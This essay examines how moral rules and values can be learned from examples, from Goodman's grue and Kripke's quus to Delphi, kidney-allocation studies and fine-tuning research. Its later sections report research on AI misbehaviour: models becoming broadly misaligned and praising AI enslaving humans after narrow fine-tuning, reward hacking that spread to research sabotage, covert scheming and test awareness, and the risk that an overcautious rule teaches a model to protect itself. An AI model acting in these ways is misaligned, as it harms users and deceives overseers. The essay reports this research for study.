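Every emerald examined so far is green. Something is *grue* if it is either green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before 2100. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for any emerald first examined in 2100 or later.

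"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a person starts with. Let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, covering blue things examined before 2100 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial, because they would need the date to define it. They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined by then.

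The count of tables shows that a learner needs some preference, and Goodman's example shows that "choose the simplest rule" supplies one only after somebody has chosen a vocabulary. The family rule looked longer than the short rule because it needed an extra clause about relatives. But if the hospital's staff used "peril" for danger from a stranger and "menace" for danger from a nurse's own relative, the family rule would permit disclosure if there is peril, the patient agrees, or the law requires it. The short rule would then be longer, because it would have to mention menace as well. Neither word refers to a particular person or date, so Hare's demand for universality doesn't exclude either rule.

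Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called these words *entrenched*. This fairly describes how people reason about emeralds, but it is less reassuring in ethics. People in a slaveholding town might have used one word for killing a citizen and another for killing a slave for centuries, and that distinction would be well entrenched.

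### Quus

Saul Kripke presented a more radical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic defines a function called *quus*, written here as ⊕:

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A woman asked for 68 plus 57 answers 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she ought to answer 5. All her earlier sums fit his claim because they used only numbers below 57.

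The problem about grue is which prediction to trust, since an emerald has a colour whatever anyone predicts. Kripke's sceptic asks instead whether there is any fact about which function the woman meant. She might say that she always meant to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might point to how she is disposed to answer. But she can't answer if the numbers are too long, and she sometimes makes mistakes. To say which of her answers are mistakes, we must already know which function she meant.

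Most people rightly go on believing that they mean addition by "plus", but a more modest version of the worry applies to the panel. Its members may never have thought about relatives when they said that nurses should disclose a secret if someone is in danger. If the committee asks them later, they may sincerely answer that of course they meant relatives too, but that answer may be a new decision rather than a report of what they meant before. If so, there was no earlier view about relatives for a learned specification to recover.

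### When examples favour the narrower rule

A learner can sometimes get more out of examples by considering how someone chose them. Suppose a teacher illustrates a rule by picking violations of it at random. One candidate rule forbids four kinds of act, and another forbids those four and four more. If the narrow rule is the right one, each of its four kinds has a probability of 1/4 of being the next example. If the broad rule is right, the probability is only 1/8. Three examples that all fall inside the narrow rule therefore favour it by 8 to 1:

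$$\frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{narrow})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{broad})}=\frac{(1/4)^3}{(1/8)^3}=8$$

If a narrow rule covers half the cases that a broad rule covers, three examples that fit both are eight times as likely under the narrow rule, assuming they are drawn at random from the cases the correct rule covers. If the broad rule were correct, it would be a coincidence that none of the examples came from its other half. This is the *size principle*. The learner must still combine this ratio with her prior beliefs, so if she began by thinking the broad rule eight times as likely, the three examples would leave her undecided.

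Nichols (2015) traces the principle to research on how people learn words in a talk abstract, *Rational learners and moral rules*. A learner who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians, for example, has reason to think it means "Dalmatian" and not "dog". In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the same principle to explain why people draw such fine moral distinctions. The main existing explanations attributed these distinctions to emotions or to an innate moral grammar.

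One such distinction is between doing and allowing. A hospital's rule might be "do not unlock the drug cupboard" or "do not let the drug cupboard stand unlocked". A nurse who finds it open and walks past violates only the second. Suppose a new nurse hears about several colleagues who got into trouble over the cupboard, all of whom had unlocked it. The size principle favours the first rule, because under the second, some of them would probably have got into trouble for walking past. She can learn the distinction from these cases without anybody explaining it.

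*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports experiments in which participants saw sample violations of a rule and inferred what it prohibited. A single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to conclude that the rule did not forbid merely allowing it. The size principle alone doesn't easily explain this, because one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1 if the broader rule covers twice as many kinds of violation.

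Participants must already have leaned towards rules about acts. This leaning could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from meeting mostly rules of this kind. They use Goodman's term *overhypothesis* for a belief about what sort of hypothesis to expect. Someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can draw one red marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be red. In the same way, someone who has mostly learnt rules about acts needs only one example to classify the next rule.

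People also have to decide what to do about acts that no rule mentions. In *Rational rules*, Nichols offers an account of how people learn to assume that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. In experiments by Nichols and Jerry Gaus (2018), participants who had learnt only prohibitions tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, while those who had learnt only permissions tended to assume that they were not. Given the panel's ten verdicts, the first sort of learner would mark all six unjudged kinds of case "permitted" and the second sort would mark them all "forbidden", so each would settle on exactly one of the 64 tables.

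Learners can even infer whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to some group. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report several experiments in which people treated widespread agreement on a moral claim as evidence that it was true for everyone.

The size principle is sound when the examples are drawn from the rule's own violations, but the developer chose the panel's examples, picking eight kinds of case about strangers and asking for a verdict on each. Every table that fits those verdicts would have produced them with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between any two such tables is 1 to 1. A learner who applied the size principle anyway would treat the absence of relatives from the examples as a sign that the permissions do not extend to them, when the developer simply didn't ask about relatives.

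Critics who favour an innate moral grammar also object that children acquire much more than one distinction, including ideas about self-defence, negligence and duress. The experiments are evidence about how people work out a rule that somebody else has in mind. They don't show whether that rule is a good one, or what a learner should do when nobody has a complete rule in mind, as with the panel.

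### Adjusting judgements and principles together

So far the learner has had to accept every verdict. Reflective equilibrium, the method on which Smith once based his hopes for convergence, lets people revise their judgements as well as their principles. Goodman was the first to propose it (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He wanted to show how people could justify their ways of drawing inferences. John Rawls later named the method and brought it into ethics.

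Critics have complained that the method is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a formal model that a computer can run. Their imaginary thinker starts with a set of judgements drawn from a fixed list of sentences, and then looks for a theory, meaning a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of judgements and theory in three ways. With a list of seven sentences and their negations, the scores are:

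$$\text{Fit}=1-\left(\frac{d}{7}\right)^2,\qquad \text{Systematicity}=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{m}\right)^2,\qquad \text{Faithfulness}=1-\left(\frac{e}{7}\right)^2$$

Here *d* counts mismatches between the theory and the current judgements. It rises by 1 for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication on which the thinker has no view. The theory has *n* principles and implies *m* sentences, including the principles themselves. The thinker has since dropped or reversed *e* of the original judgements. The overall score is a weighted average of all three, with weights that sum to 1.

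The thinker improves the score in alternating steps. She finds the best theory for her current judgements, then the best judgements for that theory, and repeats this until neither step changes anything. The score never falls, so she must stop eventually.

The sentences in Beisbart and colleagues' worked examples have no content, but we can supply some. Suppose a nurse has not yet accepted any general principle but holds these five judgements:

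- Nurses should keep quiet about patients' past affairs.
- Nurses should not warn a neighbour whom a patient has threatened.
- Nurses should not gossip.
- Nurses should tell the police about threats.
- Nurses should report infectious diseases.

There are two possible principles. "Trust first" implies the first three judgements and contradicts the one about the police. "Safety first" implies the last three and contradicts the one about the neighbour. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose, 0.35 for fit, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the process can run as follows:

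| Step | What the nurse does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts "safety first", with silence about past affairs as a second principle | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts everything this theory implies, so she now thinks that nurses may warn the neighbour | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops silence about past affairs from her theory | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops it from her judgements too | 0.992 |

She keeps the judgement about past affairs as a principle at the first step and abandons it at the third because the formula squares the mismatches. One more mismatch therefore matters a lot when the fit is already poor and very little when it is nearly perfect.

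The first step was also a tie, since "trust first" with a second principle about infectious diseases would have scored the same. The model breaks ties at random. If it had picked the other option, the nurse would have ended with "trust first", rejected telling the police, and had no view about infectious diseases. She could therefore have reached the opposite principle from the same judgements, using the same method and weights.

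Changing the weights also changes where she ends up. The first row below uses Beisbart and colleagues' weights, and the other two use different weights in the same formulas.

| Fit | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Where the nurse ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | One principle, with one original judgement dropped and another reversed |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | One principle and all five judgements, although the principle contradicts one and does not support another |
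| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Five principles, which are simply her five judgements |

Beisbart and colleagues would not count the second result as an equilibrium, because they also require the theory and the judgements to be consistent with each other. The third is consistent and changes none of her judgements, but it gives her no general principle. Beisbart and colleagues discuss several ways of choosing the weights. One is to leave the choice to the individual, and they acknowledge that the method might then seem quite arbitrary. The weights have much the same role as Ngo's *λ*, which balanced simplicity against keeping one's existing values.

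The model's measure of simplicity is also limited. A theory with one principle always gets the maximum score for systematicity, however much or little that principle covers, and the score doesn't depend on how complicated each principle is. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles and grue-like words off the list of sentences. That would work, but whoever draws up the list would have to decide which words are grue-like, which is the problem Goodman raised.

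In simulations with 500 random sets of starting judgements, 95 per cent of the endpoints had the highest score available. Of those, 75 per cent were full equilibria, in which the theory implied all of the thinker's judgements and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. The process is therefore fairly good at finding the endpoints that score highest under the given weights.

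Later simulations give less reason to expect a single answer. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform, because the results depended so much on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model to study communities. Even after guaranteeing that every individual would reach an equilibrium and placing many constraints on how individuals deliberated, they found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a few equilibria.

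### Separating values from mistakes

The nurse in the model revises judgements only to fit them to a theory. But people can also make judgements that are wrong by their own standards, because they are tired, biased or confused. Someone who wants to learn what people value, and not just copy what they do, has to separate those values from these errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't do this, even with the help of a preference for simplicity. They represent a person by two things. A *reward function* *R* gives a score to each act in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A *planner* *p* stands for everything that leads from those values to actual choices, including skill, ignorance and bias. Together they produce the person's *policy* *π*, which is what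 she would do in every possible situation:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who sees only *π* has to work out both *p* and *R*. Suppose the nurse keeps her brother's secret. Two explanations predict this choice. She may value family loyalty and have acted on it sensibly, or she may care only about the neighbour's safety but have a bias that makes her underestimate threats from people she loves.

The first result is easy to prove, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the nurse's actual policy. Each such pair fits everything she does, so her behaviour rules out no reward function. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy.

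Most people would reject such a planner as absurd and ask for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three absurd pairs do very well on this measure:

- The nurse values nothing, and her planner simply produces her policy.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks what she values most.
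- She hates doing exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks what she values least.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the nurse's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the shortest possible. The second pair implies that she never makes a mistake, and the third that she always does.

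Simplicity doesn't reliably favour a sensible explanation over its opposite. If we take the right account of the nurse's values and biases, reverse every value, and then reverse the planner so that it aims for the lowest score, the two reversals cancel out and the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour. On this account, she wants to harm her patients but is so bad at it that she usually helps them. Its description is only a few instructions longer or shorter than the original's. Even a small difference could matter, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability on the usual simplicity prior. But which description is shorter depends on the programming language, much as the shorter of two rules depended on whether the hospital had a word for peril.

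These results hold for any programming language that can express such reversals briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. The argument about reversed values doesn't need this, but the conjecture is plausible, because a full account would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and even the order of questions can change how they assess their own values.

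The practical danger is that a machine might act on the wrong values. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Assumptions about the person

People work out each other's values all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and conclude that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

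One common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, so that they usually choose what they value more and make random errors. The odds of choosing one option over another then depend on how much more the person values it:

$$\frac{P(\text{keep})}{P(\text{tell})}=e^{\,R(\text{keep})-R(\text{tell})}$$

If the nurse keeps her brother's secret nine times out of ten, this formula implies that she values keeping it by about 2.2 units more than telling. It also rules out the theory that she wants to harm her patients but always fails, since she would then have to choose the option she values less most of the time. But the formula only allows for random errors. If a bias makes her repeatedly underestimate her brother, anyone using the formula will mistake the bias for one of her values.

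Researchers can instead assume that people have particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with tendencies such as short-sighted planning. This works for biases that someone has already described. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wanted to learn biases from data rather than assume them. On the podcast AXRP (2020), he gave excessive discounting of the future as an example.

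Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make such learning possible. The first is that real people are not very far from a noisily rational planner, so a program can start with that planner and adjust it to match what people do. The second is that people plan in the same way across tasks, so a program can learn how they plan in tasks where the researcher already knows what they want, then apply this elsewhere. Both are reasonable for many everyday tasks, but the second looks weaker for the nurse, because people who judge strangers well may judge their own families badly.

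We could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may hold the only one that beats it. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. She makes the same move in both cases, though her values in this game are opposite. If we could read her thoughts as a computer program, we might find that one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

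This seems better than watching her play, because the two programs differ even where they produce the same moves. But it works only if we know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A human brain has no such labels, so someone has to interpret it. Kripke's sceptic raised a similar difficulty about the instructions people give themselves.

In a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah's essay about learning a complete account of human values from behaviour, a commenter proposed a two-stage way for people to say what they want. An AI system would first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, and then learn those values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this still needs an assumption about human error, that people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed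 that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his life to go, too. Shah added that an imperfect assumption might still bring the system close enough to people's real values for a very good outcome.

A weak assumption may be enough to exclude the most bizarre accounts. A committee can safely assume that nurses are not trying to hurt their patients and failing, since hardly anyone believes they are. The brother's case needs a more specific assumption. The utilitarian thinks that the nurse's loyalty distorts her judgement, while the defender of family ties thinks that it is something she rightly values. The committee would take a side in this dispute by classifying her loyalty as either a bias or a value. It could ask the nurse to decide, but then it would be assuming that she can tell which of her own loyalties are mistakes.

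## How learned value specifications behave on new cases

Whichever way the committee classifies the nurse's loyalty, its specification will have to produce verdicts on cases that nobody has judged. Researchers have tested learned specifications on new cases since at least 2021, but they don't all mean the same thing by a new case. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay, illustrates the range with a network that learns to recognise forks. The test might use the training forks in different lighting, another fork of similar design, or a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table. A network trained only on three-tined and five-tined forks might also be tested on a four-tined one, which resembles the training forks in most ways but has no close match among them in the feature that matters, the number of tines.

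The developer's two held-out cases were the easiest kind, while the brother's case is more like the wooden fork. Large models have the same problem as the nurse's tables. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match a model's training data but differ on other inputs.

### Delphi and the judgements of a crowd

Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was a prominent early attempt to learn moral verdicts from examples. It judges short descriptions of situations, answering "it's good" for helping a friend, for example, and "it's bad" for helping a friend spread fake news. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated, white American crowdworkers, without giving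 it any principles. There were fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions, because the researchers produced many entries by rewriting others, for instance by negating a judgement or attaching a context to an act.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version, report that Delphi's verdicts on held-out examples agreed with crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, agreed 60.2 per cent of the time without examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with some. GPT-4 agreed 79.5 per cent of the time without examples. Newer models have long since surpassed both GPT models, and the comparison favoured Delphi because only Delphi had been trained on judgements from the same collection.

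Delphi's test cases were new situations from the same datasets as its training examples, judged by the same sort of people. It scored 86.9 per cent after training on only one in a thousand of the examples and 93.2 per cent after training on all of them, so most of its success didn't depend on having a million judgements. Its earlier training on ordinary text and common-sense questions may have prepared it well, or the held-out situations may follow a few easy patterns.

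For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding contexts to simple acts, so that each new case put a familiar act in an unfamiliar combination. Delphi's verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. When the added context shifted people's judgements, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction, and it shifted by a matching amount 74.5 per cent of the time. This is better evidence of generalisation than the first test, although the researchers chose the acts and contexts themselves.

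Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that even if such a model did well on held-out data, it could at most be expected to mimic what the people polled would have said at the time. They also noticed that some of Delphi's verdicts weren't ethical judgements. For example, its output for drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is just sensible advice.

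Cases from other countries support their main point. Delphi reflected some local customs, judging a kiss on the cheek as a greeting to be normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also judged eating with the left hand to be normal in India or Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. American crowdworkers would rarely have thought about that question.

Talat and colleagues went further and called any such model unsafe, however accurate, because ethics develops through debate and a machine that issues verdicts may close the debate off. Whether it does depends on how people use it. A model that predicts what Americans would say about a case could inform a debate, as an opinion poll does. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions.

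### The same case in different words

A person who hears the same story twice in different words recognises it. A language model receives only the words, so a reworded case is a new input to it. If the model's verdict changes when only the wording has changed, it has drawn an arbitrary distinction.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such distinctions by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right. Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 sentences, most often those about poor, homeless or lower-class people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

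They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had learnt people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The two wordings may also differ in meaning. "People from North Korea have the right to equal pay" could be a claim about morality or about North Korean law, and someone who rejects it as a claim about the law hasn't denied anybody's rights. But this ambiguity can't explain all the errors, because some disagreements about homeless people and people from North Korea remained after the wording changed.

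Sometimes a learned specification fails because it ignores a difference between cases. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. A crowdworker would probably have objected to amounts far below $15 billion.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find the principles behind Delphi's answers. They reasoned that a model which generalises to unseen situations must have learnt some general principles, so they rewrote standard psychological questionnaires about morality as inputs for it. Delphi gave most weight to care and fairness and least to loyalty to one's group, similar to what other studies find among younger and more liberal Americans. It agreed with every statement that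 all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that harm is acceptable for a greater good.

This is a fair description of Delphi's tendencies, but they need not be principles. Delphi had labelled killing a bear to save a child as acceptable. It also interpreted some ordinary words differently from most people. It nearly always agreed with sentences of the form "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently because it treated "sometimes" as compatible with "always", whereas people usually use it to mean "not always". Such answers might therefore reflect how Delphi interpreted the wording rather than its values.

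Later general-purpose models handle simple rewording much better. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five families of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each worded in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The study also varied the demographic details in ten other scenarios. When the models answered at once, GPT-5.5's verdict changed in two of these scenarios and DeepSeek-V3.1's in three. When they reasoned first, each model's verdict changed in one.

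More substantial changes in presentation still affect models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story's point of view changed. Changing the models' instructions had a larger effect. Two structured ways of asking for a verdict, which differed in, for example, whether the verdict came before the explanation, produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time.

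A change of narrator can be relevant, since people who tell their own story may reveal regret or leave things out, and a human judge could reasonably take that into account. It is much harder to think of a moral reason why the verdict on a quarrel should depend on whether the answer is requested before or after the explanation.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Delphi's trainers pooled the judgements of many people. In research on kidney allocation, the model is simpler and the people are easier to study one at a time. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked a few hundred online participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in three ways. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gives eight kinds of patient.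 The researchers then fitted a score *s* to each kind, so that the chance of people choosing patient *a* over patient *b* was:

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{s_a}{s_a+s_b}$$

If one kind of patient has a score of 4 and another has a score of 1, people are expected to choose the first 80 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues used the scores in a simulated kidney exchange, but only to choose between sets of transplants that would help the same number of patients. The new cases were new pools made up of the same eight kinds of patient, the only kinds the model could represent. It could not take into account whether a patient had young children, for example.

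Later studies tested whether the judgements were stable enough to learn from. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same questions about kidney allocation in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. Slower and more difficult decisions were less stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues followed more than 400 participants over three to five sessions and found changes in 6 to 20 per cent of repeated cases. Simple models predicted people's answers less well when the answers were unstable, and the predictions got worse over time.

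These figures limit what a high score can mean. If someone departs from her usual answer at random one time in ten, two of her answers to the same question will differ 18 per cent of the time, and a model that had learnt her usual answer perfectly would still seem wrong one time in ten. A model that scored 95 per cent on one session's answers would have learnt something specific to that session.

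Some changes in people's answers are not noise. In a separate 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about their decisions. Some changed their minds while explaining themselves, and some lacked confidence because they wanted information that the description left out. A participant who decides on reflection that drinking shouldn't count against a patient has revised her view, and a specification that averages her earlier and later answers would represent neither view. Researchers can detect a changed answer by repeating the question, but they can't tell from that whether the change was an improvement, so the problem of separating values from mistakes recurs here.

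### Narrow training with broad effects

A model sometimes learns much more from its examples than anyone meant to teach it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or the treatment of people.

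The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, for instance, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was markedly lower on a wider set of questions, and the fine-tuned model often behaved normally. Answering open questions is a different activity from writing code, so this test was much further from the training examples than any of Delphi's tests were.

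Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, so the additional training alone didn't cause the misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code also didn't become misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The two sets of insecure-code examples differed only in the user's request, so what the model learnt from an example depended on the apparent reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

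*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner and colleagues, reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

One explanation is that the model learned to represent various characters from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more likely to act as a malicious one. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI support this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters, which became stronger after the harmful fine-tuning. By adjusting this pattern, they could increase or reduce misaligned answers. Further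 training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

A related explanation is that the broader change is easier to learn. A model trained on bad medical answers could learn either to give bad medical advice or to be harmful in general. Some of Turner's colleagues found that to teach a model only the narrow behaviour, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured the broader change, which was more efficient and more stable. A preference for generality may be harmless when someone is making her own moral views more consistent, but here it spread harmful behaviour beyond medicine.

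Researchers caused these failures deliberately, by choosing harmful examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem, and trained it on tasks from Anthropic's development work where those tricks earned a high score. The model learnt to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. When MacDiarmid's team told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

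### Predicting which values move together

A developer would like to foresee such effects before training a model. In *may research note*, Andy Liu (2026) studied a milder version of the problem. He wanted to predict how training a model to respect one value would change its respect for others. He chose nine prohibitions from published rules for AI systems, including ones against white lies, stereotypes and exploiting a user's psychological weaknesses.

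For each prohibition, Liu generated situations in which it conflicted with another value, such as a user's autonomy. He then fine-tuned a small language model, OLMo 2 7B, to prefer replies that respected the prohibition, and tested the result on held-out situations for all nine. He measured the effect of training on prohibition *i* on respect for prohibition *j* as follows:

$$M(i,j)=\frac{a(i,j)-a(\varnothing,j)}{1-a(\varnothing,j)}$$

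Here *a(i,j)* is how often the trained model complies with *j*, and *a(∅,j)* is how often the original model did. Suppose the original model avoids white lies 40 per cent of the time, and training it against stereotypes raises this to 70 per cent. The effect is then 0.5, because the rate rose by 30 of the 60 percentage points it could have gained. Nine prohibitions give 72 such effects of one prohibition on another.

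To predict the measured effects, Liu compared the model's internal activity when it followed a value with its activity when it violated that value. The average difference gives each value a direction, and two values are similar if their directions are close. This similarity had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the 72 measured effects, where 1 would mean it ranked them all correctly and 0 would mean it didn't help. Comparing the wording of the prohibitions predicted the effects less well.

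A correlation of 1 was not achievable, because repeated training runs on different samples of the data agreed only to about 0.8. Liu considers a more realistic ceiling to be 0.63, the correlation between the effects in one model and those in a second model he trained on the same prohibitions. Squaring the correlations suggests that the internal directions account for roughly a tenth of the variation in rank, and a second model for roughly two-fifths.

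So the side effects of training on a value aren't random, but a developer who relied on this method would often be surprised. Liu points out that 72 comparisons are few. They also aren't independent, because they share the same nine prohibitions. His models were small, and one unrelated model, Qwen 2.5 7B, resembled the original less closely than the others did. Each new case in his study was a new *value* in the same sort of conversation. He hasn't yet tested whether a value learnt in conversation carries over when a model acts on its own, for example by managing someone's email, though he gives that question as a reason for the research.

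### Examples, reasons and rules

If examples leave so much open, a developer might also state the principle. Liu compared the two approaches. Besides training the model on examples, he gave untrained copies a written instruction to respect one prohibition and measured the effect on the other eight. The pattern of side effects correlated significantly with the pattern produced by training. At least in this model, stating a value and illustrating it seem to affect neighbouring values in partly similar ways.

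Jiang and colleagues combined examples with rules in a version of Delphi that they call Delphi Hybrid. It works as follows:

1. The system rewrites a situation in several ways and splits it into parts.
2. Delphi gives a verdict on each version and each part.
3. The system adds verdicts from ten explicit rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert.
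4. It marks the verdicts that conflict, and a program looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest conflicts unresolved.

Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. It rated two paraphrases of the phrase as wrong and "achieve a greater good" as acceptable. The rules classed the killing as wrong, and combining them with Delphi's ratings gave a negative verdict. This combination raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on a set of deliberately extreme situations but lowered it by 2.0 per cent on ordinary held-out examples.

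Jiang and colleagues also tried adding examples instead of rules. They asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the public, many of them about race or gender. Training on the corrections reduced errors about human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Each remedy helped with the problem it was designed for, but the researchers tested them on different problems, so the results don't show which is better.

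The experiments on emergent misalignment are stronger evidence that reasons affect what a model learns. When the model was asked for insecure code for a class, or was given permission to cheat on a test, it learnt something different from the same behaviour. Both changes worked by making the behaviour innocent, without giving the model a moral principle. Giving it a principle that it kept breaking might therefore have had the opposite effect.

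In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model on principles, teaching it to read and reason about a short written specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training ones, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also identified situations as tests more often, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement.

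Anthropic relies more than most developers do on giving its models reasons. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more transparent and predictable, and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone build mass-casualty weapons, and tries to explain the rest of its guidance.

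One of its arguments depends on how models generalise. Anthropic fears that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good, it would also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The work on insecure code makes this fear reasonable, because training a model in a narrow habit changed its character more generally. But those studies don't show that a mildly overcautious rule would have a comparable effect, since their examples were plainly harmful.

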